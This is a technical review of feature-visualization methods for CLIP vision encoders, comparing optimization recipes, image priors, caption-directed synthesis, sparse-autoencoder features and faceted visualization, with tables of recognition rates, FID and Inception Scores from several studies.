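The researchers tested class outputs of two large transformers trained on ImageNet, ViT-L/16 and ViT-L/32. They measured how often the target network classified the generated images correctly, and how often a separate CLIP ViT-B/32 did. They used CLIP only for this evaluation, comparing each image with text descriptions of the 1,000 ImageNet classes.

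| Images | ViT-L/16: target network | ViT-L/16: CLIP | ViT-L/32: target network | ViT-L/32: CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older Fourier method | 25.3% | 1.7% | 17.0% | 10.3% |
| MACO | 44.3% | 3.9% | 24.9% | 17.5% |
| Plug-In Inversion | 100% | 15.7% | 100% | 38.5% |
| VITAL | 99.8% | 68.2% | 89.6% | 56.0% |
| Photographs | – | 64.8% | – | 65.8% |

MACO scored much worse here than its own paper suggests, perhaps because the networks, image sizes and tests differed. The target transformers recognised all the images from Plug-In Inversion, the earlier class-visualization method by Ghiasi and colleagues, but CLIP recognised only a minority. An image that the target network recognises may therefore not be widely recognisable.

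For ViT-L/16, CLIP recognised VITAL's images more often than real photographs. A photograph of a dog may also contain a sofa and a person, while the optimized image concentrates on typical features of the class. The score measures how typical an image is by CLIP's standards, which is weak evidence of whether the target network uses those features.

In a study, 58 participants rated VITAL's images higher than those of the other methods, and their free descriptions of VITAL's images came closer to the correct class. According to the supplement to *VITAL* (2025), however, the images for some ViT-L/32 classes, including scorpion and water snake, didn't clearly show their subject. The supplement reports scores for internal neurons only for the convolutional ResNet-50.

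Görgün and colleagues suggested CLIP's transformers for future work. No 2026 study appears to have applied VITAL or MACO to a CLIP encoder. The nearest work is *From Activation to Intervention* (2026), which trains sparse autoencoders on SigLIP 2's patch tokens and interprets the learned features through reconstruction.

### What a stronger prior costs

A prior can improve an image by helping the optimizer avoid meaningless patterns, or by adding natural-looking content that isn't needed to activate the target. The image may look the same in either case.

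Fel and colleagues measured part of this trade by removing components of MACO on FlexiViT. The class score is the output that the program tries to maximize, and the distance compares the image with photographs of the class inside the network:

| Method | Class score | Distance from photographs |
|---|---|---|
| MACO | 5.12 | 572 |
| MACO without mask or crops | 8.18 | 680 |
| MACO without mask, crops or noise | 11.7 | 707 |
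| Older Fourier method | 3.22 | 673 |
| Older Fourier method without random alterations | 12.4 | 736 |

Removing the mask, crops and noise more than doubled MACO's class score but made the images less natural. The mask alone hardly affected the score, so nearly all of the change came from the crops and noise. The fixed magnitudes seem to lower the score much less, since with no random alterations MACO reached 11.7 and the older method 12.4.

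MACO in its normal form also beat the older method on both measures. A better prior can therefore improve naturalness and activation together, at least compared with a worse set of alterations. The comparison covered only one classifier, and nobody has published the same comparison for a CLIP neuron, where the role of noise is already disputed.

The drawback is clearer when the prior adds content. *NeuroInspect* (2023) optimizes images to activate a neuron while pulling them towards a chosen class. Increasing the weight on the class makes the image easier to interpret but lowers the neuron's activation. Someone who sees a clear dog in such an image can't tell how much of it was needed to activate the neuron.

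Görgün and colleagues also measured how much VITAL depends on its reference images. When they corrupted some of the references for ResNet-50, CLIP's recognition of the resulting images fell from 66.6% to 47.3% at the highest level of corruption, although ResNet-50 itself still recognised 99.9% of them. Much of what made the images recognisable to CLIP therefore came from the reference photographs.

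An optimized image should match the photographs that most activate its target. VITAL builds the image from those photographs, so a match is almost guaranteed and is weak evidence that the image is legible. A fair test on a CLIP neuron would build the image from half of the top photographs, then ask people to use it to pick out the other half from a set that also contains unrelated photographs.

The researcher should also measure the neuron's response to the finished image. Görgün and colleagues did this for 90 neurons in ResNet-50, comparing optimized images with the 50 photographs that activated each neuron most. A VITAL image activated the neuron more strongly than a top photograph about 56% of the time. MACO's images did so only 26% of the time, even though MACO maximizes activation directly. One possible reason is that MACO optimizes enlarged crops, while the test may have used whole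 images.

Generators impose an even stronger prior. *DEXTER* can only produce images that a fixed diffusion model draws for some prompt. It targets an ordinary classifier, but CLIP's text encoder turns the prompt into the vector that guides the diffusion model. Using this method on the matching CLIP image encoder would be partly circular, since the two encoders were trained together. A clear picture of a music festival could reflect what the text encoder and the diffusion model associate with a word as much as what the neuron detects.

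Even MACO's mild prior could hide some of the features CLIP has learned. Fel and colleagues acknowledged that an informative image may need a spectrum unlike that of natural photographs. CLIP was trained on web images, which include printed text, diagrams and screenshots with many sharp edges. Magnitudes averaged over ImageNet may therefore suit a neuron that responds to fur better than one that responds to lettering. For OpenCLIP models trained on LAION, a researcher could average the magnitudes over LAION instead and see whether the images change.

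Running several priors on the same neurons would help separate the network's contribution from the prior's. Useful candidates are the original recipe, MACO with each set of magnitudes, and the gradual increase in resolution that Kazemi and colleagues used for images matched to captions. A skull that appears under all of them and strongly activates the neuron each time most likely comes from the neuron, while one that appears only when the reference photographs contain skulls most likely comes from the photographs.

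## Directions set by text, by data and by sparse autoencoders

Besides individual neurons and coordinates, researchers have targeted directions in CLIP derived from captions, image collections and sparse autoencoders.

Captions are the simplest source, because CLIP's text encoder turns any sentence into a vector in the space of the final image embedding. If E(x) is the embedding of image x and u is the caption's vector, the program maximizes their cosine similarity:

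score(x) = E(x) · u / (‖E(x)‖ ‖u‖)

Dividing by the lengths means that an image can't score higher just by making its embedding longer.

When a caption sets the direction, the researcher knows in advance what the image should show and can easily check whether the optimization worked. But the researcher chose this direction rather than finding it in the network. A clear picture of a volcano shows that the embedding contains enough information about volcanoes to guide the pixels, but not that any neuron or attention head responds to volcanoes.

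### Enlarging an image in stages

In 2024, Kazemi and colleagues optimized images to match captions, mostly using ViT-B/16. Their program starts with a 64-by-64-pixel image, enlarges it to 128 by 128 after 900 steps and to 224 by 224 after 1,800, and stops after 3,400. The early image is too small to hold fine detail, so the composition forms before the texture. At every step, the program randomly rotates, shifts, rescales and recolours copies of the image, and adds noise with a probability of one half.

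Many of the printed images are easy to name. The image for a panda as a mad scientist mixing chemicals combines all the parts of its caption. However, the caption "A big dog chasing a small kitten" produced a big kitten chasing a small dog. In other experiments, CLIP treated a caption largely as a collection of words, so this error probably comes from the embedding rather than the optimization.

The images can exaggerate what CLIP has learned. For the caption "A successful student in university", a second CLIP model classified 98 of 100 images as showing a man. Because the optimization favors any change that raises the score, even a slight advantage for male faces could lead nearly every run to produce a man. The 98% figure therefore doesn't measure how strongly CLIP associates success with men.

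An optimized image can also match its caption and still contain something unrelated. An automatic safety checker detected sexual imagery in images from three separate runs with the caption "A beautiful landscape". Kazemi and colleagues then searched a list of 11,913 words for those closest to the caption and those closest to the optimized image. The words near the caption were harmless, such as "scenic" and "mountains", while those near the image were mostly insults and obscenities. They attributed such results to poorly filtered training data, but optimized images may instead have unusual embeddings that happen to lie near rare words. Repeating the search with real landscape photographs would help distinguish these explanations.

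The study also compares OpenAI's and OpenCLIP's weights for the same architecture, ViT-B/16. With each model, the researchers made 100 images for each of nine celebrity names and counted how many the safety checker flagged. It flagged 387 of 900 images from OpenAI's model, 228 from an OpenCLIP model trained on LAION-400M, and 128 from one trained on LAION-2B. The training data can therefore strongly affect what an optimized image shows, even when the architecture and recipe stay the same. However, the checker uses an OpenAI CLIP encoder, so it may flag images optimized on OpenAI's weights more readily.

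### Direct Ascent Synthesis

Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, optimize all levels of detail together instead of enlarging the image in stages. They write the image as a sum of layers:

I = ½ + ½ tanh( Σ resize(Pᵣ) )

Each layer Pᵣ is a colour image of r by r pixels, where r runs from 1 to 224. The function tanh keeps the final colour values between 0 and 1. The method works as follows:

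1. Enlarge every layer to full size and add the layers up.
2. Make 32 copies of the image. Shift each copy at random by up to 56 pixels horizontally and vertically, and add noise with a standard deviation of 0.2.
3. Encode the copies and compute their similarity to the caption.
4. Adjust the values in all layers at once, using the gradient, and repeat for 100 steps.

A row of four pixels shows why this favours coarse structure. Suppose the row is the sum of three layers with one, two and four values, which the program stretches to four pixels by copying. The single value in the coarsest layer affects all four pixels, so its gradient is the sum of the four pixel gradients. Each value in the middle layer affects two pixels, so its gradient is the sum of their two gradients.

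If the four pixel gradients are (1, 1, 1, 1), the gradients in the three layers are 4, 2 and 1. With a step size of 0.01, every pixel rises by 0.01 × (4 + 2 + 1) = 0.07. If the pixel gradients are (1, −1, 1, −1), they cancel in the two coarser layers, and each pixel changes by only 0.01. Ordinary gradient ascent on the pixels would change each pixel by 0.01 in both cases. The layers therefore make a uniform change seven times as fast as an alternating one.

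This advantage also depends on the optimizer. Fort and Whitaker used plain stochastic gradient descent, which keeps it. Adam moves every value by a similar amount however large its gradient is, so in the example the advantage would fall from seven times to about three.

The layers don't rule out any image, because the finest layer can represent any picture by itself. Like the older Fourier method, they change only the path of the optimization. A long enough run might still fill the image with fine noise, so it may matter that the published runs are short. Fort and Whitaker say they have no complete theory of why the method works so well.

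They show the effect of the layers with three pictures. Optimizing the pixels directly gave a noise-like pattern, adding the random alterations and using several encoders gave some structure, and then adding the layers gave a coherent image. They also report that random shifts and noise are both necessary, so the dispute about noise in the neuron images applies here too.

In one generated image, power fell to about a quarter with each doubling of spatial frequency, roughly as it does in natural photographs. MACO imposes such a pattern in advance, but here it emerged during optimization. This isn't good evidence that CLIP has learned what natural images look like, because the layers themselves favour low frequencies.

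The experiments used three ViT-B/32 encoders together, one with OpenAI's weights and two with OpenCLIP weights trained on different datasets. According to Fort and Whitaker, a single encoder is enough, and using three improves the images only marginally. But a pattern that excites just one encoder gains little when the program averages the gradients of all three, so the combination acts as another image prior. The images are therefore weak evidence about any one encoder. Some CLIP models worked particularly badly for no obvious reason, but Fort and Whitaker don't name them.

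The examples include volcanoes, Cambridge on a winter night and national flags. The flags are recognisable but imperfect, and quality varied between runs and captions. The target can also be a photograph's embedding. Although a ViT-B/32 embedding has only 512 numbers, images optimized to match one recovered the photograph's main subjects, style and overall layout. Fort and Whitaker chose all the examples and reported no scores.

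Many of the images also needed extra captions. CLIP responds to written words, so the optimization tends to spell out the caption in the picture. To prevent this, Fort and Whitaker gave the caption "Optical Character Recognition" a negative weight, usually −0.3. They often added a phrase about high-quality rendering with a weight of 0.3. The target is then a weighted sum of several text vectors:

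v = u(caption) − 0.3 u(lettering) + 0.3 u(rendering)

CLIP matches lettering in an image to the caption. Subtracting the lettering makes the picture more attractive but hides part of what the encoder responds to.

### Implicit Inversion

*Implicit Inversion Turns CLIP into a Decoder* (D'Orazio, Briglia and colleagues, 2026) represents the image as a small neural network that maps a pixel's position to its colour, and adjusts the network's weights instead of the pixels. The network has more than 260,000 weights and the image has 150,528 colour values, so there are no fewer values to adjust. The early layers mostly produce broad waves and the later layers finer ones. The program moves the highest learning rate from the early layers to the later ones, so the coarse structure settles first.

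The full method uses OpenAI's ViT-B/32 and three further aids:

- **A robust starting image.** The program searches LAION-Aesthetics, a subset of LAION-5B, for the image whose caption best matches the prompt. It fits the small network to a heavily blurred copy of that image. During fitting, it deliberately disturbs the weights in harmful ways, so that later updates are less likely to distort the picture.
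- **Alignment of text and image vectors.** Captions and images occupy slightly different regions of CLIP's embedding space. The program takes the 256 caption-image pairs closest to the prompt, finds the rotation that best maps their caption vectors onto their image vectors, and applies it to the prompt's vector.
- **An anchor to natural images.** The program averages the embeddings of the eight most similar real images, giving closer matches more weight. It then penalizes the optimized image for moving away from this average.

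D'Orazio and colleagues compared their images with those of earlier methods on 10,000 captions from MS-COCO, a collection of captioned photographs. They used two standard scores. The first is FID, the distance in feature space from the tests of MACO. It compares the mean μ and covariance Σ of a classifier's features for generated images and for photographs:

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr( Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½ )

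For a single feature, the FID is the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations. If photographs have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 3, and generated images have a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 1, the FID is 1 + 4 = 5. A low FID therefore requires generated images to be close to photographs in both average and variety.

The Inception Score uses only the generated images. It is high when a classifier is confident about each image and the images fall into many different classes:

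IS = exp( E[ KL( p(y|x) ‖ p(y) ) ] )

Here p(y|x) is the classifier's prediction for one image, p(y) is the average prediction over all images, and KL measures the difference between them. If the classifier were certain about every image and assigned an equal number of images to each of ten classes, the score would be 10.

Neither score checks whether an image matches its caption. For that, the researchers used CLIPSIM, the similarity between the caption and the image according to CLIP:

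| Method | FID (lower is better) | Inception Score | CLIPSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kazemi and colleagues | 140.1 | 4.8 | 61.4 |
| Direct Ascent Synthesis, one encoder | 161.8 | 5.7 | 22.7 |
| Direct Ascent Synthesis, three encoders | 121.6 | 8.36 | 36.9 |
| Implicit Inversion without the three aids | 92.7 | 9.5 | 46.9 |
| Implicit Inversion | 72.5 | 9.5 | 38.6 |

The paper says that its method halves the FID of Direct Ascent Synthesis and nearly doubles its Inception Score. This is roughly true compared with the one-encoder version of Direct Ascent Synthesis: the method's FID is 55% lower and its Inception Score 67% higher. Compared with the three-encoder version, which Fort and Whitaker used for their own experiments, its FID is 40% lower and its Inception Score only 14% higher. The method still improves on both scores while using one encoder instead of three. The table also suggests that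 adding encoders to Direct Ascent Synthesis helps more than marginally.

The image with the highest CLIP score isn't necessarily the most natural. The images from Kazemi and colleagues had by far the highest CLIPSIM and the lowest Inception Score. When D'Orazio and colleagues left out the deliberate disturbances during fitting, CLIPSIM rose from 38.8 to 43.0 on a smaller set of captions, but FID worsened from 107.1 to 121.0. The aids make the images more realistic partly by keeping the optimization away from the images CLIP scores highest.

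The method uses no trained image generator and doesn't change CLIP's weights, but the full version's pictures don't come from CLIP alone, because it takes information from real photographs at three points. In one test, the researchers started from images that didn't fit the prompt, such as a lake for a prompt about oranges. The content still followed the prompt, but the starting image influenced the layout and especially the colours. The layout and colours of the full version's images therefore aren't reliable evidence about CLIP.

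The version without the aids gives better evidence. It starts from random weights and still has a lower FID than Direct Ascent Synthesis. Its improvement in FID over the one-encoder version is about three quarters of the full method's, so most of the gain doesn't depend on the retrieved photographs. The paper says this version beats Direct Ascent Synthesis on every measure, but on a second dataset, Flickr30k, the three-encoder version of Direct Ascent Synthesis had a higher Inception Score (7.1 against 6.6).

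Removing the schedule that moves from broad waves to fine ones worsened the images most, raising FID from 107.1 to 185.1. All three caption methods favor coarse structure, whether by enlarging the image, adding layers or scheduling the learning rates. This appears to matter more than how they store the image.

The encoder's sensitivity to fine patterns may also matter. D'Orazio and colleagues list an FID of 42.3 for CLIPAG, a method that first fine-tunes CLIP to resist adversarial examples. The robust ResNet-50 in the human experiment showed a similar advantage.

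These methods don't require a caption. A program could use the same layers or schedule to maximize a neuron inside the encoder, and Fort and Whitaker suggest intermediate layers as future work. Testing neurons this way would show whether the neuron images need heavy noise or only some strong preference for coarse structure.

### Principal components of painting embeddings

A direction can also come from the embeddings of a set of images. Principal component analysis finds the direction along which the embeddings vary most, then the perpendicular direction along which they vary most, and so on. Asperti (2026), in *On the Separation of Human and AI-Generated Images in CLIP Embedding Space*, applied it to paintings by people and by image generators, mostly using ViT-L/14 at 336 pixels. The two groups largely separated along the first two components, although the analysis did not use labels marking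 the paintings as human or AI.

An image's position along the first component is

p₁(x) = (E(x) − μ) · v₁

where E(x) is the normalized embedding, μ is the average embedding and v₁ is the component's direction. These directions depend on the chosen paintings, and a collection of street photographs would give different ones.

To find out what the first component responds to, Asperti did not start from noise. The program started from an existing AI-generated painting x₀ and added a limited change:

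x = x₀ + ε tanh(w)

It adjusted w to move the image along the component, with a penalty on total variation. No colour value could change by more than ε. In four printed examples, the largest change was below 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the paintings looked almost the same. But they moved 0.21 to 0.40 along the component, which brought some of them much closer to the human paintings.

The four printed examples may not be typical. They moved roughly three to five times as far as the average for the whole collection of AI-generated paintings, which was 0.079 in a later comparison.

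The limit on the changes prevents a new subject from appearing, so the lack of one does not mean that the feature visualization failed. The results show that CLIP's embedding is very sensitive to changes that people barely notice. The same sensitivity fills unconstrained images with noise. To see the component itself, one could start from noise and use the layers of Direct Ascent Synthesis, with v₁ in place of a caption. The result might still have no nameable subject, since the component separates two kinds of paintings rather than two kinds of objects.

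The component also behaves differently on ordinary paintings and on optimized ones. Reducing the ordinary paintings to 112 by 112 pixels and enlarging them again largely preserved the separation, so it doesn't depend on very fine detail. Converting them to greyscale also had little effect. A good next test would be to resize an optimized painting the same way. If its movement along the component disappears, the optimization probably relied on fine patterns that contribute little to the original separation.

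#### Optimizing through a surrogate

Asperti also optimized paintings without using CLIP's gradient. A scattering transform first reduced each image to a list of numbers (113 in one version) describing the strength of patterns at several scales and orientations. A small surrogate model was trained to predict the first component from these numbers. The program changed the painting to raise or lower the surrogate's prediction, and CLIP was then used to measure how far the finished painting had actually moved along that component.

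The surrogate works as a strong prior, because the program gains nothing from patterns that don't change the scattering numbers. Paintings optimized through the surrogate moved about a quarter as far as those optimized directly through CLIP. The scattering numbers therefore capture some of what moves the component, but probably miss much of it.

A surrogate that predicts well doesn't necessarily guide the optimization well. One version explained 54% of the variation in the component and moved the paintings by an average of 0.020. A version with more scattering numbers explained 60% but moved them by only 0.015. Predictions on existing paintings can rely on correlations that don't hold once the program changes pixels. Replacing CLIP with any simpler model in activation maximization could cause the same problem.

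Asperti also concludes that scores such as FID may reward differences that people don't notice or care about, because these scores depend on features from a vision network. The scores for Implicit Inversion would be more convincing alongside a test in which people named the subject of each image.

### Sparse-autoencoder features

Captions and principal components give directions in the final embedding, but a sparse autoencoder can find them in any layer. To approximate a token's activation vector z, it multiplies each learned direction nⱼ by a feature activation fⱼ:

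z ≈ b + Σ fⱼ nⱼ

A program can target each feature by maximizing either the dot product of z with the direction nⱼ or fⱼ, which the autoencoder computes with a separate set of weights.

Maximizing the dot product with nⱼ and maximizing fⱼ can give different images when features overlap. Suppose n₁ = (1, 0) and n₂ = (0.8, 0.6). If only the second feature is present, with strength 1, then z = (0.8, 0.6), and its dot product with n₁ is 0.8. An image optimized for this dot product might show the second feature's subject if that feature is easier to excite. The autoencoder can avoid this by computing f₁ with the vector (1, −1.33), whose dot product is 1 with n₁ and about 0 with n₂. Maximizing fⱼ is therefore the better test of what the feature detects.

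Studies of CLIP nearly always illustrate these features with real images, as *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* does for ViT-B/32. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) takes a patch that the user selects and finds other images that activate the same features. *Interpreting and Steering Features in Images* instead produces new images by editing an embedding and passing it to an image generator, which supplies much of the visual content.

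A few optimized images exist. An informal experiment in 2024 trained an autoencoder on the class token of a large CLIP vision transformer and visualized four of its features. The image for a tennis feature contained rackets, balls and the letters "ATP", the initials of the professional players' association, matching the photographs. Four chosen features are too few to show how often the method works. Thasarathan and colleagues produced more images for SigLIP, but these are also unscored.

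Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues (2024), in *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots*, obtained a recognisable image for the direction of a concept they chose in CLIP's ViT-L/14. They also showed that someone can alter a model so that such images mislead.

Two studies of ordinary classifiers, neither of which used CLIP, suggest that autoencoder features are promising targets. In *SALVE*, Flovik (2025) optimized an image for one feature of a convolutional ResNet-18. Circular shapes emerged from the noise and developed into golf balls. This was an easy case, because the network had only ten classes and single features in its final layer corresponded closely to single classes. The result still agrees with the large gain that Yamauchi and colleagues found for autoencoder directions in a transformer classifier.

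CLIP's features may be harder to isolate than a language model's. In the autoencoders for ViT-B/32, each patch typically activated 300 to 700 features, compared with 20 to 50 for each token in GPT-2. An image optimized for one feature will probably activate many others. A researcher should therefore record whether the target stands out among the active features, and whether the autoencoder reconstructs the optimized image's activations as accurately as those of photographs. If the reconstruction is poor, the feature's label is not reliable for that image.

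Steering is an independent check on an optimized image. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* sets a feature to a high value in every patch, instead of changing the pixels to raise it, and records which words CLIP then matches to the image. For example, raising one feature moved most of the probability to the word "dragon".

The study scores each feature by adding up the squared changes in the words' probabilities. The score is about 1 if nearly all the probability moves to one word, and 4 × 0.25² = 0.25 if it spreads evenly over four. Of 12,000 features examined in layer 11, 1,322 scored above 0.10, and about 100 moved essentially all the probability to a single word. A high score doesn't prove that a feature has one meaning, because its few words can be unrelated, as in the study's hypothetical pair of "carrot" and "organization".

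The proportion of steerable units was similar for autoencoder features and the network's own neurons. The autoencoder's advantage is its much larger number of features. In samples of a quarter of each, steering features reached about 550 of 5,000 words, compared with about 50 for neurons.

The roughly 100 features that strongly favour one word would make a good first test for activation maximization in CLIP. A researcher could optimize an image for each feature, ask people who haven't seen the words to name what the images show, and compare their answers with the words and the top photographs. If people named the right subject for most features, that would show that optimized images can be used to identify autoencoder features in CLIP, at least those with a simple effect on its output. Features with a more diffuse effect would need a separate test, since no single word describes what their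 images should show.

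## How convolutional CLIP compares

In March 2021, Goh and colleagues at OpenAI published visualizations of neurons in CLIP's convolutional encoders in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, 21 months before Ghiasi and colleagues published their transformer images. They worked mainly on RN50x4, an enlarged version of the convolutional network ResNet-50.

RN50x4 takes images of 288 by 288 pixels. Its last convolutional layer has 2,560 channels, each with one value at every position of a 9-by-9 grid. Goh and colleagues call each channel a neuron. An attention layer then pools the 81 positions into the image embedding.

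### What the neurons respond to

Many of these neurons respond to one subject in several forms. The "Spider-Man" neuron, for example, responds to photographs of the costume, comic drawings, spiders and the written word "spider". Goh and colleagues sorted them into families, including people, emotions, world regions, religions, brands, holidays, art styles and abstract topics. Region neurons respond to place names, architecture and clothing, and many also respond to the corresponding part of an unlabeled world map.

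The optimized images often show the subject clearly. The image for a Jesus neuron shows a baby in the arms of the Virgin Mary. The image for a South Africa neuron contains the word "Imbewu", which the researchers did not recognise and later found to be the title of a South African television drama. The word is unusually good evidence that the content came from the network, because they could not have expected it.

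The article's main diagram shows selected examples from four CLIP models. Each neuron appears with either a plain optimized image or one steered towards a theme, whichever illustrated the neuron better. The researchers chose the labels after looking at hundreds of images. OpenAI also published optimized images and top-activating dataset images for every neuron in RN50x4, so readers of the article aren't limited to the selected examples for that model.

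The researchers also checked a sample of 50 neurons from the last convolutional layer. They judged 38 (76%) interpretable, with a 95% confidence interval of 64% to 88%. Another nine (18%) were polysemantic but had facets that made sense, and three (6%) were uninterpretable. With only three cases, the true share of uninterpretable neurons could be from about 1% to 17%.

The researchers judged neurons using optimized images, dataset images and the English words that most activated each neuron when drawn as pictures, so the 76% doesn't measure how often activation maximization works on its own. A neuron whose top words are all Australian cities could count as interpretable even if its optimized image were a blur. The researchers also made the judgements themselves, and the article doesn't describe how they chose the sample.

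They used the words to estimate how common regional neurons are. For 64 neurons in RN50x4 (2.5%), the five most exciting words were all geographic. Counting words linked indirectly to a place, such as "hockey" for Canada, they estimated that about 4% of neurons are regional, or up to 8% on a looser definition.

For a few neurons, they labelled images from the whole range of activations, not just the extremes, without seeing how strongly each image activated the neuron. One neuron for East Africa responded most strongly to flags, country names and other national symbols. At medium activations, which are much more common, it responded mostly to people's ethnicity. An image optimized for this neuron could be legible and match the photographs that activate it most, yet give a poor idea of what usually activates it. This neuron is a practical example of the gap that Geirhos and colleagues proved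 can exist between a unit's extremes and its ordinary behaviour.

Some of the labels also predicted how the model would behave. A neuron that responds to piggy banks also responds to dollar signs, so the researchers pasted "$$$" onto 1,000 ImageNet photographs in eight places. A classifier built on RN50x4 then labelled 36.4% of them as piggy banks. Adding the word "trash" led it to predict a waste container 95.4% of the time. The researchers got the idea for these attacks from the neurons' responses to text, so the results support the labels more than they support the optimized images.

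### Faceted feature visualization

A neuron that responds to a face, a logo and a written name is hard to visualize. According to Goh and colleagues, ordinary optimization often produces either an incoherent mix of these facets or an image of only one.

An earlier remedy was to start from different real images instead of noise. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) reports that this did not always work, because the result sometimes changed to a different facet from that of the starting image. Starting images that blended two facets usually led to only one of them.

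Goh and colleagues instead changed the objective, so that a researcher could ask for a particular facet. Their method, faceted feature visualization, works as follows:

1. Collect images of a theme, such as faces.
2. Train a linear classifier to tell them apart from generic natural images, using the activations of an early layer. Call its weights w.
3. Optimize an image x to maximize

f(g(x)) + wᵀ( g(x) ⊙ ∇f(g(x)) )

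Here g(x) is the list of early-layer activations, and f is the rest of the network up to the neuron. The first term is therefore the neuron's activation, as usual. The gradient ∇f measures how much the neuron's activation would change with a small increase in each early activation. The symbol ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry, so g(x) ⊙ ∇f(g(x)) estimates how much each early unit contributes to the neuron. The second term adds the contributions typical of the theme and subtracts those untypical of it.

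Suppose the early layer has four units, which detect eyes, emblems, letter strokes and skin. The neuron's activation is twice the sum of the first three, and it ignores skin. The face classifier has the weights w = (1, −0.5, −0.5, 1). Five possible images then score as follows:

| Image | Early activations | Neuron | Facet term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face | (3, 0, 0, 2) | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Logo | (0, 3, 0, 0) | 6 | −3 | 3 |
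| Written name | (0, 0, 3, 0) | 6 | −3 | 3 |
| Mixture of all three | (1, 1, 1, 0) | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Bare skin | (0, 0, 0, 12) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without the facet term, the face, the logo, the name and the mixture all score 6, so which one appears is random. Adding the term makes the face score highest. Using a classifier trained on text would make the written name score highest instead.

A simpler objective would reward the theme directly by adding wᵀg(x). In the example, the face would then score 11 and bare skin 12, so the program would fill the image with skin and leave the neuron inactive. Goh and colleagues found that this objective gave much worse images. They believe the gradient filters out early activity unrelated to the neuron.

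The filter is easy to see in a convolutional network that uses ReLU, a nonlinearity that sets negative values to zero. Between the points where units switch on or off, such a network is linear, so ∇f stays constant. The gradient of the whole objective with respect to the early activations is then

(1 + w) ⊙ ∇f

Plain optimization pushes the four early units in the proportions (2, 2, 2, 0), while the face version uses (4, 1, 1, 0). The face version favours eyes over the other facets but still does not push skin.

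The method can also mislead, because a large enough weight in w can turn a minor input into the main subject of the picture. A clear face in a face-steered image therefore shows that something typical of faces contributes to the neuron's activation, but not how much. Reporting the activation for each faceted image would help, because an important facet should activate the neuron about as strongly as the plain image does. The classifier's training images also come from outside CLIP. For the face theme, they came from two public portrait collections.

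The formula does not require a convolutional network. A researcher could apply it to the supposed music neuron in a CLIP transformer, using themes such as text, objects and performers, though attention would make the simple reweighting only approximate. No such images appear to have been published.

### Which large models were hard to visualize

In a note to the article, Goh and colleagues wrote that they had struggled to make feature visualization work on the largest CLIP models, for reasons that remained unclear. They didn't name the models, and since the largest CLIP encoders in use today are transformers, a reader could easily take the note as an early report that the method works poorly on CLIP transformers.

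It almost certainly refers to convolutional networks. The same passage describes CLIP as a ResNet for images joined to a transformer for text, and calls RN50x4 "mid-sized". Radford and colleagues trained five ResNets, and RN50x4 is the third largest:

| Encoder | Image side (pixels) | Width of last convolutional layer | Parameters in image encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| RN50 | 224 | 2,048 | 38 million |
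| RN101 | 224 | 2,048 | 56 million |
| RN50x4 | 288 | 2,560 | 87 million |
| RN50x16 | 384 | 3,072 | 167 million |
| RN50x64 | 448 | 4,096 | 420 million |

The difficult models were therefore most likely RN50x16, RN50x64 or both. The wording doesn't strictly exclude ViT-L/14, a transformer OpenAI had also trained, but the article never discusses a transformer image encoder.

When the article appeared, nobody outside OpenAI could investigate the problem, because OpenAI was still deciding whether to release models larger than RN50x4. It released the weights of RN101 and RN50x4 with the article, those of RN50x16 in July 2021, and those of RN50x64 in January 2022.

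The larger networks take larger images, which may be part of the reason. An image for RN50x64 has 602,112 adjustable colour values, compared with 248,832 for RN50x4, so a meaningless pattern can add up small gains in activation across more values. The settings may also have been wrong for these networks. Zimmermann and colleagues note that researchers developed most choices in feature visualization on a single network, GoogLeNet, which is far smaller than any of these. Goh and colleagues refer readers to their faceted method in a note, so they may have suspected that neurons with many facets were part of the problem.

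Later work weakens the explanation that the larger networks have no neurons with recognisable subjects. *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* (Bu and Gandelsman, 2025) studied the last layer of OpenAI's RN50x16, with further results for RN50x64, using photographs and text descriptions rather than optimized images. One neuron in RN50x16 responded to butterflies, and its best-matching words included "wings" and "butterfly". The examples are few and some were selected, so they don't show how common such neurons are.

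The same study gives a reason why a single image may represent these neurons badly. A neuron can have somewhat different effects through different heads of the attention layer that pools the grid. When Bu and Gandelsman projected each neuron's contribution through each head onto a fixed direction for that neuron and head, ImageNet accuracy stayed at 70.7%. It fell to 66.9% when they used only one direction per neuron for all heads. The butterfly neuron's contribution through one head, for example, was largest for clothing with butterflies on it.

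Activation maximization could also target such a neuron-head pair by maximizing Σ aᵢzᵢ, where zᵢ is the neuron's activation at position i and aᵢ is the head's attention to that position. This might separate some facets without a classifier trained on outside images. Bu and Gandelsman found that the pairs are less polysemantic than whole neurons but still polysemantic, so it wouldn't separate all of them.

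### The two records side by side

| | Convolutional CLIP | CLIP transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Main encoders | OpenAI's RN50x4 | ViT-B/16 and ViT-B/32, weights unspecified; OpenAI's ViT-L/14 |
| Unit | Channel of the last convolutional layer, after a ReLU | Feed-forward expansion neuron, after a GELU |
| Width | 2,560 | 3,072 in base models, 4,096 in ViT-L/14 |
| Recipe | Standard feature visualization, with optional facets | Random shifts, colour changes and heavy noise, with a smoothness penalty |
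| Images in the main study | Chosen | Chosen |
| Unselected images | Every neuron in RN50x4 | Apparently one layer of ViT-L/14 |
| Success rate | 38 of 50 neurons interpretable, using several kinds of evidence | None |
| Concepts reported | People, places, emotions, brands, abstract topics | Death, music, repetition, viewpoint, composite pictures |

Work on convolutional CLIP is better documented than work on the vision transformers, but neither body of work includes a measurement of how often an optimized image is legible on its own. The closest is the test with people, where optimized images for randomly chosen units of a CLIP ResNet-50 helped less than photographs did. That result doesn't contradict the 76% figure, because the network is smaller than RN50x4 and the test used units from many layers.

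Convolutional CLIP and the transformers probably differ less in the concepts they represent than the published results suggest. Goh and colleagues used images from the same distribution as CLIP's training data, pictures of words, and web searches for particular people. Ghiasi and colleagues compared their optimized images only with ImageNet photographs. If a neuron in ViT-B/16 responded to a politician, its top ImageNet photographs might show only men in suits. The lack of reported person and region neurons in the transformers is therefore weak evidence that they have none.

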